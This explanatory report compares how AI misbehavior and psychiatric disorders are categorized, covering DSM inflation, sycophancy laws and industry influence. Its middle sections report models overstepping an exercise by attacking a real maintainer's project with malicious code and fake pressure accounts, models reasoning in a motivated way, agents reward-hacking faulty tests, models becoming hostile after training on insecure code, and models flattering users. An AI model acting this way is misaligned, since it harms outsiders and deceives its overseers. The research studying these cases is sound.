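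The differences between models were small. The largest was Opus 4.7's lean toward caution, at 0.24 standard deviations from the average conversation. Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.14 the other way, so the two models were 0.38 apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 61 percent of the time. Differences among the three models account for about 3 percent of the variation in caution. Calling Opus 4.7 "the cautious model" may be fair across thousands of conversations, but it is little help in predicting how cautious any one of them will be.

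Claude's values also shifted with language. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most rigorous in English and Russian. Someone who showed it a business plan in Hindi might therefore think better of the plan than someone who showed it the same plan in Russian. Anthropic doesn't know how much of this shift comes from uneven training data, or how much of it users would want. For a regulator, this means a value profile describes a model in a particular language. Claude was most cautious in English, so an English-only test would overstate its caution for most of the world.

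### Whether a label predicts conduct

In follow-up studies, psychiatric researchers check whether a diagnosis predicts what happens to a patient. The closest equivalent for an AI system is to check whether a label given in one situation predicts what the system does in another.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, so a propensity is a rate even for one model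 in one set of tests.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run in a simulation. They restarted it just before the attack, when the model was working from a summary of its earlier steps. To this summary they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

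With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When it continued the task instead of answering, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers also added a section that said "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. A rater who saw only the answers might well have recorded "harm prevention", which would have been a fair label for the answers but a poor guide to what the model did.

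Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. But the result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

The gap doesn't prove that the answers were insincere. While working, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, in which case there was nobody to harm. But its reasons were weak. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also keep. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model finish its task, which they take as a sign of motivated reasoning.

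They also tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent and Claude Opus 5 in 1 percent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Yet Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 had both attacked often in the replay, where they took over an attack already under way. A developer could therefore classify GPT-5.5 as safe or dangerous depending on which test it used.

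The two models that scored zero also differed. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as not being able to create an account. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. The same score covered unlike cases, as a diagnosis of depression can, and a scenario with fewer obstacles might separate them. (Opus 5.5 also often suspected that it was taking a safety test, so its zero is hard to interpret.)

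Other agents can change a model's conduct too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and agents could pass it only by cheating in a way their instructions prohibited. When copies of GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. When they could see a teammate's cheat, listed as accepted in a shared record, 94 percent cheated.

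The model was the same in both conditions. An evaluator who tested it alone would have called it honest and been wrong about how it behaves in a team. Lone agents also cheated more often when Vaid added one sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 without it.

A label can still apply across situations, however. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. All the problems involved programming, so this doesn't show that the model is honest about everything. Vaid also cites an experiment by other researchers in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, which is a reason not to rank companies by Opus 5.5's result.

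### Values or style

Even when a model's choices are consistent, evaluators may misread what explains them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to separate two explanations for consistent choices. Suppose a user always prefers an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The user may care about avoiding harm or may just like formal writing. The researchers gave models up to 40 such choices, then swapped the styles and asked which option the user would prefer.

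Nine models chose the option with the user's apparent value 30 percent of the time and the one with the familiar style 70 percent. Telling them to follow the value raised the first figure, but it stayed below 50 percent. The user's earlier choices fit both explanations equally well, so a model that followed the style made no logical error. Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that it should give priority to the value because people care more deeply about values than about style.

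The benchmark measures only how models interpret a user, but evaluators could use the same design to study a model's own conduct. If a model refuses requests that are both harmful and rude, evaluators need to test polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones to tell which feature it responds to.

### What benchmarks measure

Few AI benchmarks get this kind of scrutiny. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models, and many were meant to measure a disputed concept, such as reasoning or harmlessness, but didn't define it clearly. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) attribute such problems to a wider habit among AI researchers, who tend to judge a study by its scale and mathematics and may not ask for proof that a benchmark measures what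 it is supposed to.

Psychological tests written for people raise a further problem when given to a language model, which may have read the test and its usual answers during training. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite an audit of 25 studies that gave such tests to language models. Most of the studies hadn't checked whether the model had already seen the test, or whether the test works in a model as it does in people.

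*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) adds that small changes in a question's wording can change which value a model appears to hold. In 2022, Google's LaMDA gave conflicting answers depending on whether a question described family as "important" or "unimportant". Newer models may be more consistent, but testing a single wording can't show that they are. Johnson also warns that benchmarks can reify one culture's view of values. If developers all report the same "fairness" score, people may forget that somebody chose what counted as fair.

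### Tests that psychiatrists can't run

AI researchers have much better ways to test a category than Robins and Guze had. Each of the old tests has an equivalent for models:

| Test | For a mental disorder | For an AI trait |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical picture | Do the symptoms occur together? | Do the behaviors occur together in many models? |
| Separation | Can doctors tell it from other disorders? | Can researchers change it without changing other traits? |
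| Follow-up | Do patients have a similar course? | Does it persist in new tasks and new conversations? |
| Family | Do relatives have it too? | Do models built from the same parent have it too? |
| Laboratory | Is there a biological marker? | Is there an internal feature that produces the behavior? |

The biggest advantage, as the experiment with Claude Haiku showed, is that researchers can compare identical copies of a model.

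Schulz and Scheuber also recommend checking whether a change survives in a new conversation. If it doesn't, the cause was the text the model was reading, not a change in the model. The DSM makes a similar distinction for amphetamine, which can cause a psychosis that looks like schizophrenia but usually clears up within days of stopping the drug. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. The figure fell to 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so most of the effect depended on the conversation. None of the six AI lists has a standard way to record this difference, although it affects the remedy. A developer might fix such cheating by changing what agents can see, without retraining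 the model.

Training can also produce lasting changes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The copy then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to programming. Another copy, trained on similar insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class, didn't become hostile. The results show that the apparent intent behind the code mattered as well as the code itself, and that training a model in one kind of misconduct can produce others.

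In their 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen and colleagues looked inside models for three named traits: "evil", sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them) and hallucination. They told a model to show a trait, then to avoid it, and computed the average difference in the model's internal activity. Adding this difference to the activity while the model answered strengthened the trait, and subtracting it weakened the trait.

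The traits weren't fully separate, however. Chen and colleagues trained copies of two small models on various datasets, many of them flawed, and measured how far the training had shifted each copy's internal activity toward a trait. The shift predicted how strongly the copy showed that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97, but it also predicted the other traits, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.86. The three labels do correspond to something inside the models, but the traits may not be independent.

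Such tests can't support every claim a label suggests. GPT-4 gives more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and calmer ones after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other companies to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts, and the models predicted the same two changes. GPT-4 may therefore have just continued the text the way human writing usually does. Of the 43 studies Schulz and Scheuber audited, most compared the model with an identical copy, but none ruled out this explanation.

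That is a serious objection to calling a model anxious in the human sense, which some of the lists modeled on psychiatry might lead readers to do. It matters less for a regulator, because customers deceived by a model have lost their money even if the model was imitating deceptive people in its training data.

Researchers could test the European Code's propensities in the same way. They would train one copy of a model to deceive users, another to ignore the law, a third to resist changes to its goals, and a comparison copy on harmless data. They would then test every copy for all three behaviors in situations unlike its training. Each of the first three copies would give two measurements of behavior that its training hadn't targeted, for a total of six. If someone publishes such a study by the end of 2028, at least four of the six should rise at least a fifth as much as the behavior that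 the copy was trained to show.

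## Why the number and reach of categories grow

If depression shades into ordinary unhappiness, a committee has to choose where the disorder begins, and a later committee can move the line. Allen Frances thought the drafters of DSM-5 had moved many of these lines much too far, and accused them of "diagnostic hyperinflation". Wakefield (2015), in *DSM-5, psychiatric epidemiology and the false positives problem*, quotes his prediction that psychiatrists would soon mislabel normal grief, gluttony or the forgetfulness of old age as illness in many millions of people.

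Category inflation, the growth in the number and reach of categories, can happen in three ways. A new edition can add a category, as DSM-5 did with binge eating disorder. It can loosen the criteria for an existing category, as DSM-5 did when it cut the weekly binges required for bulimia from two to one. Or doctors can apply the same criteria to milder cases. A later edition can reverse the first two changes, but it may do little to change doctors' habits.

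Haslam (2016), in *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder*, also distinguishes two directions of growth. Horizontal expansion takes in new kinds of problems, as when DSM-III added extreme shyness as social phobia. Vertical expansion takes in milder versions of problems the manual already covered. In 1980, for example, post-traumatic stress disorder required an event outside normal human experience, but by 1994 the manual had dropped that requirement and accepted more indirect exposure to other people's traumas. A new category can expand the manual in either direction. Haslam treats binge eating disorder as vertical expansion because it is a milder relative of bulimia.

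### What a count of diagnoses leaves out

The DSM lists more diagnoses than it used to, but researchers disagree on the count. Haslam starts from 106 diagnoses in DSM-I and reports growth of 72 percent in the second edition and 46 percent in the third. Roger Blashfield and colleagues published different totals in 2014.

| Edition | Haslam | Blashfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-I (1952) | 106 | 128 |
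| DSM-II (1968) | about 182 | 193 |
| DSM-III (1980) | about 266 | 228 |
| DSM-III-R (1987) | – | 253 |
| DSM-IV (1994; revised 2000) | over 300 | 383 |
| DSM-5 (2013) | – | 541 |

The number of diagnoses in the DSM depends on whether a subtype or an "unspecified" entry counts as a separate diagnosis. The APA counts only specific disorders, and by its method the total fell from 172 in DSM-IV to 157 in DSM-5.

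Even an agreed count of diagnoses wouldn't measure how many people qualify for one. DSM-II split DSM-I's single diagnosis of "sexual deviation" into eight, which added seven to the count without necessarily covering anyone new. DSM-5 merged several older diagnoses into somatic symptom disorder, which covers distress about physical symptoms. This lowered the count, but Frances and other critics think the merged diagnosis also covers people who are reasonably worried about a serious illness.

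### Whether the criteria have loosened

To measure how each revision changed diagnosis rates, Fabiano and Haslam (2020), in *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, collected studies in which researchers had diagnosed the same people under two consecutive editions. They then divided the rate under the later edition by the rate under the earlier one. If 15 percent of a group had a disorder under DSM-5 and 10 percent under DSM-IV, the ratio would be 1.5. The 476 ratios they found averaged 1.0.

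The researchers reported in The Conversation that the averages were 1.11 for DSM-III-R, 0.95 for DSM-IV and 1.01 for DSM-5. None of the three differed reliably from 1, and their product is about 1.07. Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and autism expanded in DSM-III-R, and generalized anxiety disorder and several eating disorders expanded in DSM-5. About as many disorders shrank, including autism in DSM-5. The result went against Haslam's own 2016 claim that diagnostic criteria tended to loosen over time.

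Guy Boysen had reached the opposite conclusion by reading the diagnostic criteria. In *Revision of the DSM and Conceptual Expansion of Mental Illness* (2011), he judged whether each change to 81 disorders would in theory let more or fewer people qualify. He found that 63 percent of the disorders became more inclusive, and that every edition he studied moved in that direction overall. *Expansion of the Concept of Mental Disorder in the DSM–5* (Boysen and Ebersole, 2014) reports that only 16 percent had become more exclusive. It found a smaller imbalance in DSM-5, where 36 percent of 83 disorders became more inclusive and 25 percent more exclusive.

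(Their table of individual disorders shows 22 looser and 32 tighter, which contradicts those percentages. But its last 17 scores run in numerical order from −1 to −3, so someone probably sorted part of the column by mistake.)

Both findings can be true because Boysen counted changes in wording, while Fabiano and Haslam counted patients. In studies of generalized anxiety disorder that Boysen and Ebersole cite, shortening the required duration from six months to three raised prevalence by 18 percent, while requiring both restlessness and muscle tension, instead of either one, lowered it by 45 percent. Boysen's method would give these changes equal weight, so it could record a net broadening even if one large narrowing offset several small broadenings and the number of patients stayed the same.

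The method can also get the direction of a change wrong. DSM-IV required "several" violent outbursts, over any period, for a diagnosis of intermittent explosive disorder. DSM-5 requires either three within a year or frequent verbal arguments without violence. Boysen and Ebersole score the new criteria as two steps tighter, but Wakefield estimates, speculatively, that they raise the disorder's prevalence by about half.

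Fabiano and Haslam's average has limits too, because it can stay flat while the share of people with a diagnosis grows. If one disorder rises from 10 to 12 percent of the population (a ratio of 1.2) and another falls from 1 to 0.8 percent (a ratio of 0.8), the ratios average 1.0. But if nobody has both disorders, the share of people with a diagnosis rises from 11 to 12.8 percent. Studies of hospital patients may also miss some loosening of criteria, because most of those patients are ill enough to qualify under any edition.

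An average of 1.0 doesn't show that the original criteria were right, either. The DSM-5 committee combined DSM-IV's separate diagnoses of substance dependence and milder "abuse". According to Wakefield, the committee agreed that abuse wasn't a valid disorder but had decided in advance to keep the overall rate about the same, so it required only two symptoms out of eleven. Fabiano and Haslam's test would show no inflation there, yet many of the people diagnosed might have no disorder.

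Frances was therefore wrong if he meant that the DSM's criteria generally loosen. He had a stronger case about particular disorders and about the addition of new ones. Neither method can measure additions, because a new disorder has no earlier criteria or rate to compare.

### More diagnoses under the same criteria

The DSM's criteria for ADHD stayed the same from 1994 to 2013. Yet in national surveys analyzed by Susanna Visser and colleagues, the share of American children whose parents reported an ADHD diagnosis rose from 7.8 percent in 2003 to 11.0 percent in 2011. This increase of about 40 percent compares with the 1 percent average change that Fabiano and Haslam found when DSM-5 replaced DSM-IV. Some of the increase may come from doctors diagnosing children they would previously have missed.

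Doctors also seem to apply the criteria to children who are merely young. In a 2010 study, Todd Elder compared American children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school. ADHD had been diagnosed in 8.4 percent of those born just before it, who were usually the youngest in their class, and in 5.1 percent of those born just after, who were usually the oldest. A few weeks' difference in age can't explain such a gap, so adults were probably comparing the youngest children with older classmates and mistaking immaturity for a disorder. This shows how much a diagnosis can depend on something other than the written criteria, though it doesn't prove that doctors became less strict over time.

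### Grief, gaming and blood pressure

Until 2013 the DSM excluded normal reactions to a recent death from the diagnosis of depression. In DSM-IV this bereavement exclusion lasted two months, and it didn't apply to people who were suicidal, felt worthless or had other severe symptoms. DSM-5 replaced it with a note that leaves the decision to clinicians' judgment. A widow who feels sad, sleeps badly, has no appetite, can't concentrate and takes no pleasure in anything can now be diagnosed with depression two weeks after her husband's death.

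Supporters of the change feared that the exclusion kept depressed people from getting treatment. They argued that the excluded patients had suicide rates and responses to medication like those of other depressed patients. They also asked why the manual made an exception for a death but not for a divorce or a lost job.

Wakefield, a leading opponent of abolishing the rule, answers that the evidence on medication came from one small study without a control group, and that four population surveys contradicted the claim about suicide attempts. In follow-up studies, people whom the rule excluded were no more likely to become depressed later than people who had never been depressed. That suggests the rule identified normal grief fairly well. The comparison with divorce is a good argument against limiting the rule to bereavement, but extending the rule to other losses would have met that objection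 just as well as abolishing it did.

In 2022 the APA added prolonged grief disorder to the DSM. An adult can qualify a year after a death if intense longing for the dead person, or preoccupation with them, has continued almost daily for the past month along with at least three of eight other symptoms. The reaction must also go beyond what the person's culture expects. ICD-11 has a similar diagnosis but requires only six months.

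The best argument for this addition is that prolonged grief responds to a therapy designed for it. In a 2016 trial with 395 adults, led by Katherine Shear, about 83 percent of those who received this therapy with a placebo improved substantially, compared with 55 percent of those who received only the placebo. Adding an antidepressant to the therapy made almost no difference to grief. A category that directs people to an effective therapy is easier to justify than one that only relabels their sadness, even though critics worry that diagnosing grief after a set time treats slow mourning as an illness.

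Gaming disorder took less time to become official. In 2013 DSM-5 listed "internet gaming disorder" as a condition needing further study. WHO made gaming disorder a full diagnosis in ICD-11, which its member states adopted in 2019. The patient must have lost control over gaming, put it ahead of other interests and continued despite harm. The pattern must seriously disrupt the person's life, normally for at least a year.

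Many of the clinicians who wanted a gaming disorder diagnosis were in East Asia. They already had patients who were missing school, work or sleep because of gaming, and ICD-10 had no specific code for it. Espen Aarseth and colleagues replied in an open paper that the research was weak and based too much on studies of drugs and gambling. They feared that parents and doctors would treat a healthy hobby as an illness, or miss the depression behind the gaming. Estimates of how many people have the disorder depend heavily on the measure. A 2017 study by Andrew Przybylski and colleagues found that at most 1 percent of adults in four countries might qualify under the DSM's proposed criteria, while a later pooled estimate by Matthew Stevens and colleagues was about 3 percent. Because ICD-11 requires serious disruption, most keen players won't qualify if doctors apply the criteria as written.

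The largest jump happened outside psychiatry. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. Paul Muntner and colleagues calculated that this raised the share of American adults with the condition from 31.9 to 45.6 percent, adding about 31 million people. The ratio is 1.43 by Fabiano and Haslam's measure.

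The cardiologists had strong evidence from the SPRINT trial of 9,361 adults at raised risk of heart disease. Doctors aimed to bring the upper blood pressure number below 120 in one group and below 140 in the other. The group with the lower target had 25 percent fewer heart attacks, strokes and related events, and 27 percent fewer deaths. Opponents, including the American Academy of Family Physicians, objected that the trial's participants weren't typical patients and that intensive treatment caused more fainting and kidney injury. European cardiologists kept the threshold for high blood pressure at 140/90 the following year.

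The new guideline didn't recommend drugs for most of the 31 million, however. The share of adults for whom it recommended medication rose by only 1.9 percentage points, because at the lower readings it recommended drugs only for people with other risks. The guideline separated the label from the treatment, and regulators could do the same with an AI list, for example by requiring a developer to investigate mild flattery but imposing a penalty only when users are harmed.

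### What collects under "other"

Most growth starts with people who almost fit an existing diagnosis. Boysen and Ebersole note that the specialists who revise a diagnosis worry mainly about missing patients who fall just outside the criteria. Critics add that some specialists have financial reasons to widen them. Committees also sometimes add a disorder to limit how often another is diagnosed. DSM-5's drafters created disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, for children with severe temper outbursts, partly because doctors were diagnosing too many such children as bipolar.

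Until a committee revises the categories, clinicians record these patients under a residual diagnosis, labeled "other" or "not otherwise specified", for people who fit no named category. These residual groups can become very large. In 2005 Christopher Fairburn and Kristin Bohn estimated that about 60 percent of outpatients with eating disorders had the residual diagnosis. DSM-5 then gave binge eating its own entry and loosened the criteria for anorexia and bulimia. Some of the growth that Fabiano and Haslam found in eating disorders therefore probably came from patients who already had a diagnosis and got a more specific one.

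Whether a disorder has grown can depend entirely on whether researchers count residual diagnoses. In a South Korean study by Young Shin Kim and colleagues, which Boysen and Ebersole cite, 1.64 percent of children met DSM-IV's criteria for autistic disorder or Asperger's disorder, and 2.20 percent met DSM-5's criteria for autism spectrum disorder. Including children with DSM-IV's residual diagnosis for related problems raises the earlier figure to 2.64 percent. The category therefore shrank by about a sixth, though it appears to have grown by a third if those children are left out.

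ICD-11 has a residual entry next to gaming disorder, called "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours". Matthias Brand and colleagues have proposed that clinicians use it for compulsive shopping, pornography use and social media use. If many clinicians do, a later committee will have patient numbers to cite when it considers giving these problems their own names.

### Four open entries in the Chinese standard

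The standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China has a residual entry in each of the four groups that it treats as illegal or unhealthy:

- other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations
- other types of discriminatory content
- other commercial violations
- infringement of other legitimate rights and interests

These entries let an assessor fail an answer for a fault that isn't listed. The standard lists eight kinds of discrimination, such as by gender, age or region, but not discrimination by poverty or divorce. An assessor can still count an answer that demeans divorced people as "other". The entry about prohibited content has a clearer limit, since the assessor must be able to point to a law or regulation. But it also grows whenever new content is prohibited, without a change to the standard.

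Drafters have a good reason to include such entries. They can't foresee every harmful answer, and a company could otherwise defend a cruel answer by saying that nobody had listed it. But under these entries, a company can't know in advance everything it has to prevent.

Providers supply much of the content of these entries themselves. The standard requires at least 140 test questions on the four entries, which is 7 percent of the smallest permitted question bank. It also requires at least 100 keywords for "other discrimination", and providers must update their keywords weekly and their questions monthly. Each provider therefore has to decide what "other discrimination" means, and can change its answer every month while the official list stays at 31 risks.

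Psychiatrists learned from the DSM's residual diagnoses which patients the named categories were missing. Chinese drafters could learn what their own categories miss if providers recorded what was wrong with each answer filed under "other". A count of those answers would show only that the list had gaps.

### Sycophancy becomes a legal term

In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used "sycophants" to describe imagined future models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, turned the idea into a measurement in December 2022. They put an invented user's biography before a question and checked whether the model gave the answer such a user would favor. On questions about philosophy and language research, their largest models gave that answer more than 90 percent of the time.

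In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues extended the term "sycophancy" to models that drop a correct answer when a user doubts it, or praise a text more highly when the user claims to like it. Both groups defined sycophancy by a comparison in which a researcher changes what the user seems to want, keeps the question the same and checks whether the answer changes. Praise for a good poem isn't sycophantic by this test if the model would have praised it anyway.

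The word became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o. That December, a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies to demand safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* quotes the letter's concern about a rise in "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) explains that the letter used the term for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval, which is nearly Cotra's wording.

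The attorneys general based this threat on existing law. They argued that such answers could be "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users, and that states already require companies to warn of risks and avoid selling defective products. They were applying existing law to more conduct, much as doctors diagnosed more children under unchanged criteria. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI under existing consumer protection laws in October 2026.

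New York did write a new law. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with the state's attorney general and the advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* (2026). The first version, published by the New York State Senate, covered answers that put flattery or sycophancy ahead of the user's safety. The final text covers any that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on October 28, 2026, and from January 1, 2027 it will prohibit companion chatbots from using this and 11 other features with minors. Levy reports that a court could order a company that breaks the law to pay damages, shut down the chatbot or destroy data.

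*New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law doesn't define flattery, and asks whether "That's a smart question" would violate it. That remark would pass Sharma's test if the question was smart and the model said so to everyone. A court might still find a violation, because the statute mentions neither accuracy nor a comparison between users. The word has stayed the same since 2022, but it may now cover a teacher's ordinary encouragement.

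In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version of the law would cover tutoring software, coding assistants and shopping tools. The final law exempts some chatbots that can't respond outside a narrow purpose, such as customer service, but Popular AI notes that an open-ended tutor isn't automatically exempt. Broad wording is a reasonable choice because a prosecutor may struggle to prove that a model valued flattery above a child's safety. A narrower rule could have avoided that problem by prohibiting praise that is false or encourages a dangerous plan.

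The law also has a residual entry that lets the attorney general use regulations to add other designs that deceive users or simulate a relationship. The list can therefore grow without another vote in the legislature.

### How AI lists will probably grow

Regulators could measure the effect of new wording before they adopt it, which psychiatrists can rarely do as easily. New York could have taken 10,000 stored conversations between chatbots and teenagers and had the same raters apply both versions of the flattery clause. If 100 conversations violated the first version and 2,000 violated the second, the ratio would be 20, far above any of Fabiano and Haslam's averages. Legislators might still have preferred the broader version, but they would have known how much they were adding. Regulators could also use the stored conversations to detect looser application of the same wording. If next year's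 raters flag more of them, the increase comes from the raters, because the conversations are the same.

The flattery clause shows that definitions can loosen quickly while legislators are still drafting. Once a rule is in force, officials have easier ways to extend it than loosening its definitions. They can add an entry, use a catch-all entry or apply an old term to new conduct, all without reopening wording that companies have built their tests around. The history of medical classification also suggests that existing definitions will tighten about as often as they loosen.

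By the end of 2028, new entries should outnumber loosened definitions across the European Code's ten propensities, the Chinese appendix and New York's 12 features combined. This count includes any designs that New York's attorney general adds by regulation. By then, at least one regulator or attorney general should also have taken formal action over a chatbot's flattery under a law that doesn't mention flattery or sycophancy.

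## Who decides what goes on the list

New York's attorney general can now add entries to the state's chatbot law by regulation. Committees of specialists revise the DSM, and WHO's member states adopt the ICD. All of them hear from people who stand to gain or lose from the wording. A drug company can sell to more patients if a definition widens, and people who carry a diagnosis may want to be rid of it. Capture means influence over a classification by parties with such a stake. It need not be corrupt, and interested parties have also corrected errors in the manuals.

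### Drug money and the DSM

American drug and device companies must report what they pay doctors, and the federal government publishes the figures in a database called Open Payments. In *Undisclosed financial conflicts of interest in DSM-5-TR* (2024), Davis, Diianni and colleagues used it to look up the people who worked on the 2022 text revision of DSM-5. Of the 168 contributors, 92 were physicians based in the United States and so covered by the database. Fifty-five of them (60 percent) had received payments between 2016 and 2019, totaling $14.2 million.

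Most of the money went to a few people. The Transmitter's *Physicians who oversaw diagnostic manual's revision had pharma funding* reports that one group of 12 received $8.4 million, including $2.7 million for a single member. That group revised the chapter on movement disorders caused by medication, such as the involuntary movements that antipsychotics can produce. Another physician received just under $14 over the whole period. About 71 percent of the money was for research, which often pays for a study rather than the doctor's time. But 19 contributors shared $1.8 million for services such as speaking at company events, according to The Hospitalist (2024). The medical ethicist Bernard Lo told the newspaper that such paid speakers are basically salespeople and should not write guidelines.

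"Undisclosed" in the study's title means undisclosed to the public. Contributors did report their interests to the APA, which had published such reports for DSM-5 but not this time. The APA told The Hospitalist that the chairs and the steering committee, who reviewed every proposed change, could not have more than $5,000 in industry income. An internal committee read everyone else's disclosures, and text by people with a possible conflict went through an extra review. The payment data fit this account for the leadership. BMJ Group's *Panel members for new psychiatric ‘bible’ received over $14m from industry* notes that only two of the six task force members in the study had received any payments, totaling $196 for one and $793 for the other.

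The study can't show whether the money changed the manual, because Davis and colleagues counted payments but didn't compare them with changes to the text. Lisa Cosgrove, who led the research, told The Transmitter that outsiders can't make that comparison because the APA didn't publish transcripts of the meetings or the reasons for its decisions. William Narrow, the former research director of DSM-5, said he had seen no decision made to benefit the industry. He was well placed to notice an obvious favor, but less well placed to notice the unconscious bias that worries Cosgrove.

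Cosgrove also found that the panels with the most ties covered disorders for which drugs are the first treatment. Companies may have been seeking influence there, but they also need specialists in those fields to run their drug trials, so the same pattern would appear even if nobody were trying to influence the DSM.

### Panels that widened their definitions

In *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013) looked across medicine and found 16 publications in which expert panels had changed the definitions of 14 common conditions, such as asthma and high blood pressure. Ten widened a definition, one narrowed it, and five had an unclear effect. On the panels that disclosed their interests, an average of 75 percent of members had ties to industry, typically to seven companies each. Three companies that sold blood pressure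 drugs each had ties to eight of the 11 people who created the new category of "pre-hypertension".

Moynihan and colleagues reject the inference from these figures that money widens definitions, because they had no comparison group, but their data allow a rough comparison. Among the publications for which they give a percentage, an average of 72 percent of panel members had ties where the definition widened, and 73 percent where it didn't or the effect was unclear. On the panel that narrowed its definition, of anemia in kidney disease, 15 of the 17 members had ties. Fourteen publications are too few to rule out an influence. But if nearly every panel has such ties, the ties can't explain why some panels widened their definitions and others didn't.

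Research on treatment guidelines offers weak evidence that conflicts of interest influence recommendations. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 systematic review that compared guidelines with and without such conflicts. Those with conflicts were 1.26 times as likely to make favorable recommendations, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 1.69, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight decrease to a large increase.

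A more damaging finding is that none of Moynihan's 16 publications rigorously assessed the harm that a wider definition might do. Money could explain this, but so could specialists' attachment to the disorders they study, which Allen Frances told The Hospitalist is a much bigger problem than financial conflicts. In his experience, specialists always want to expand their diagnosis. He would consult them but leave the decision to a neutral board with many family doctors, because primary care doctors write 80 percent of psychiatric prescriptions. His explanation is plausible but as hard to test as the one about money, since specialists sit on nearly every panel.

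### The vote on homosexuality

DSM-I classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and even the strict Feighner criteria of 1972 included it. By then, evidence against this view had been available for well over a decade. In the late 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker gave psychological tests to 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. Psychiatrists had mostly studied patients and prisoners, who were likely to be troubled whatever their sexual orientation. Drescher (2015) writes in *Out of DSM* that American psychiatry largely ignored the newer research.

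Gay activists disrupted the APA's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, and the APA responded by giving them places on its panels. In 1972 the psychiatrist John Fryer spoke there as "Dr. H Anonymous", in disguise because he feared for his career. Meanwhile Robert Spitzer reviewed the other diagnoses and concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or impaired a person's general ability to function, and that homosexuality didn't. In December 1973 the APA's trustees voted to remove it.

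Psychoanalysts who opposed the decision demanded a vote of the whole membership. In 1974, 58 percent of about 10,000 voters supported the trustees. Critics still cite this vote as proof that psychiatrists settle scientific questions by ballot. Drescher answers that the losing side had asked for the vote, and that members were voting on the trustees' decision, not on the diagnosis. The second point is weak, because overturning the decision would have kept the diagnosis.

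Research alone couldn't have settled whether homosexuality was a disorder. Hooker could show that gay men were no more disturbed than other men, but somebody still had to decide whether a disorder requires disturbance. Astronomers faced a similar choice in 2006, when they voted on a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality* compares the two decisions and notes that protests, rather than a single discovery, set off the psychiatric one.

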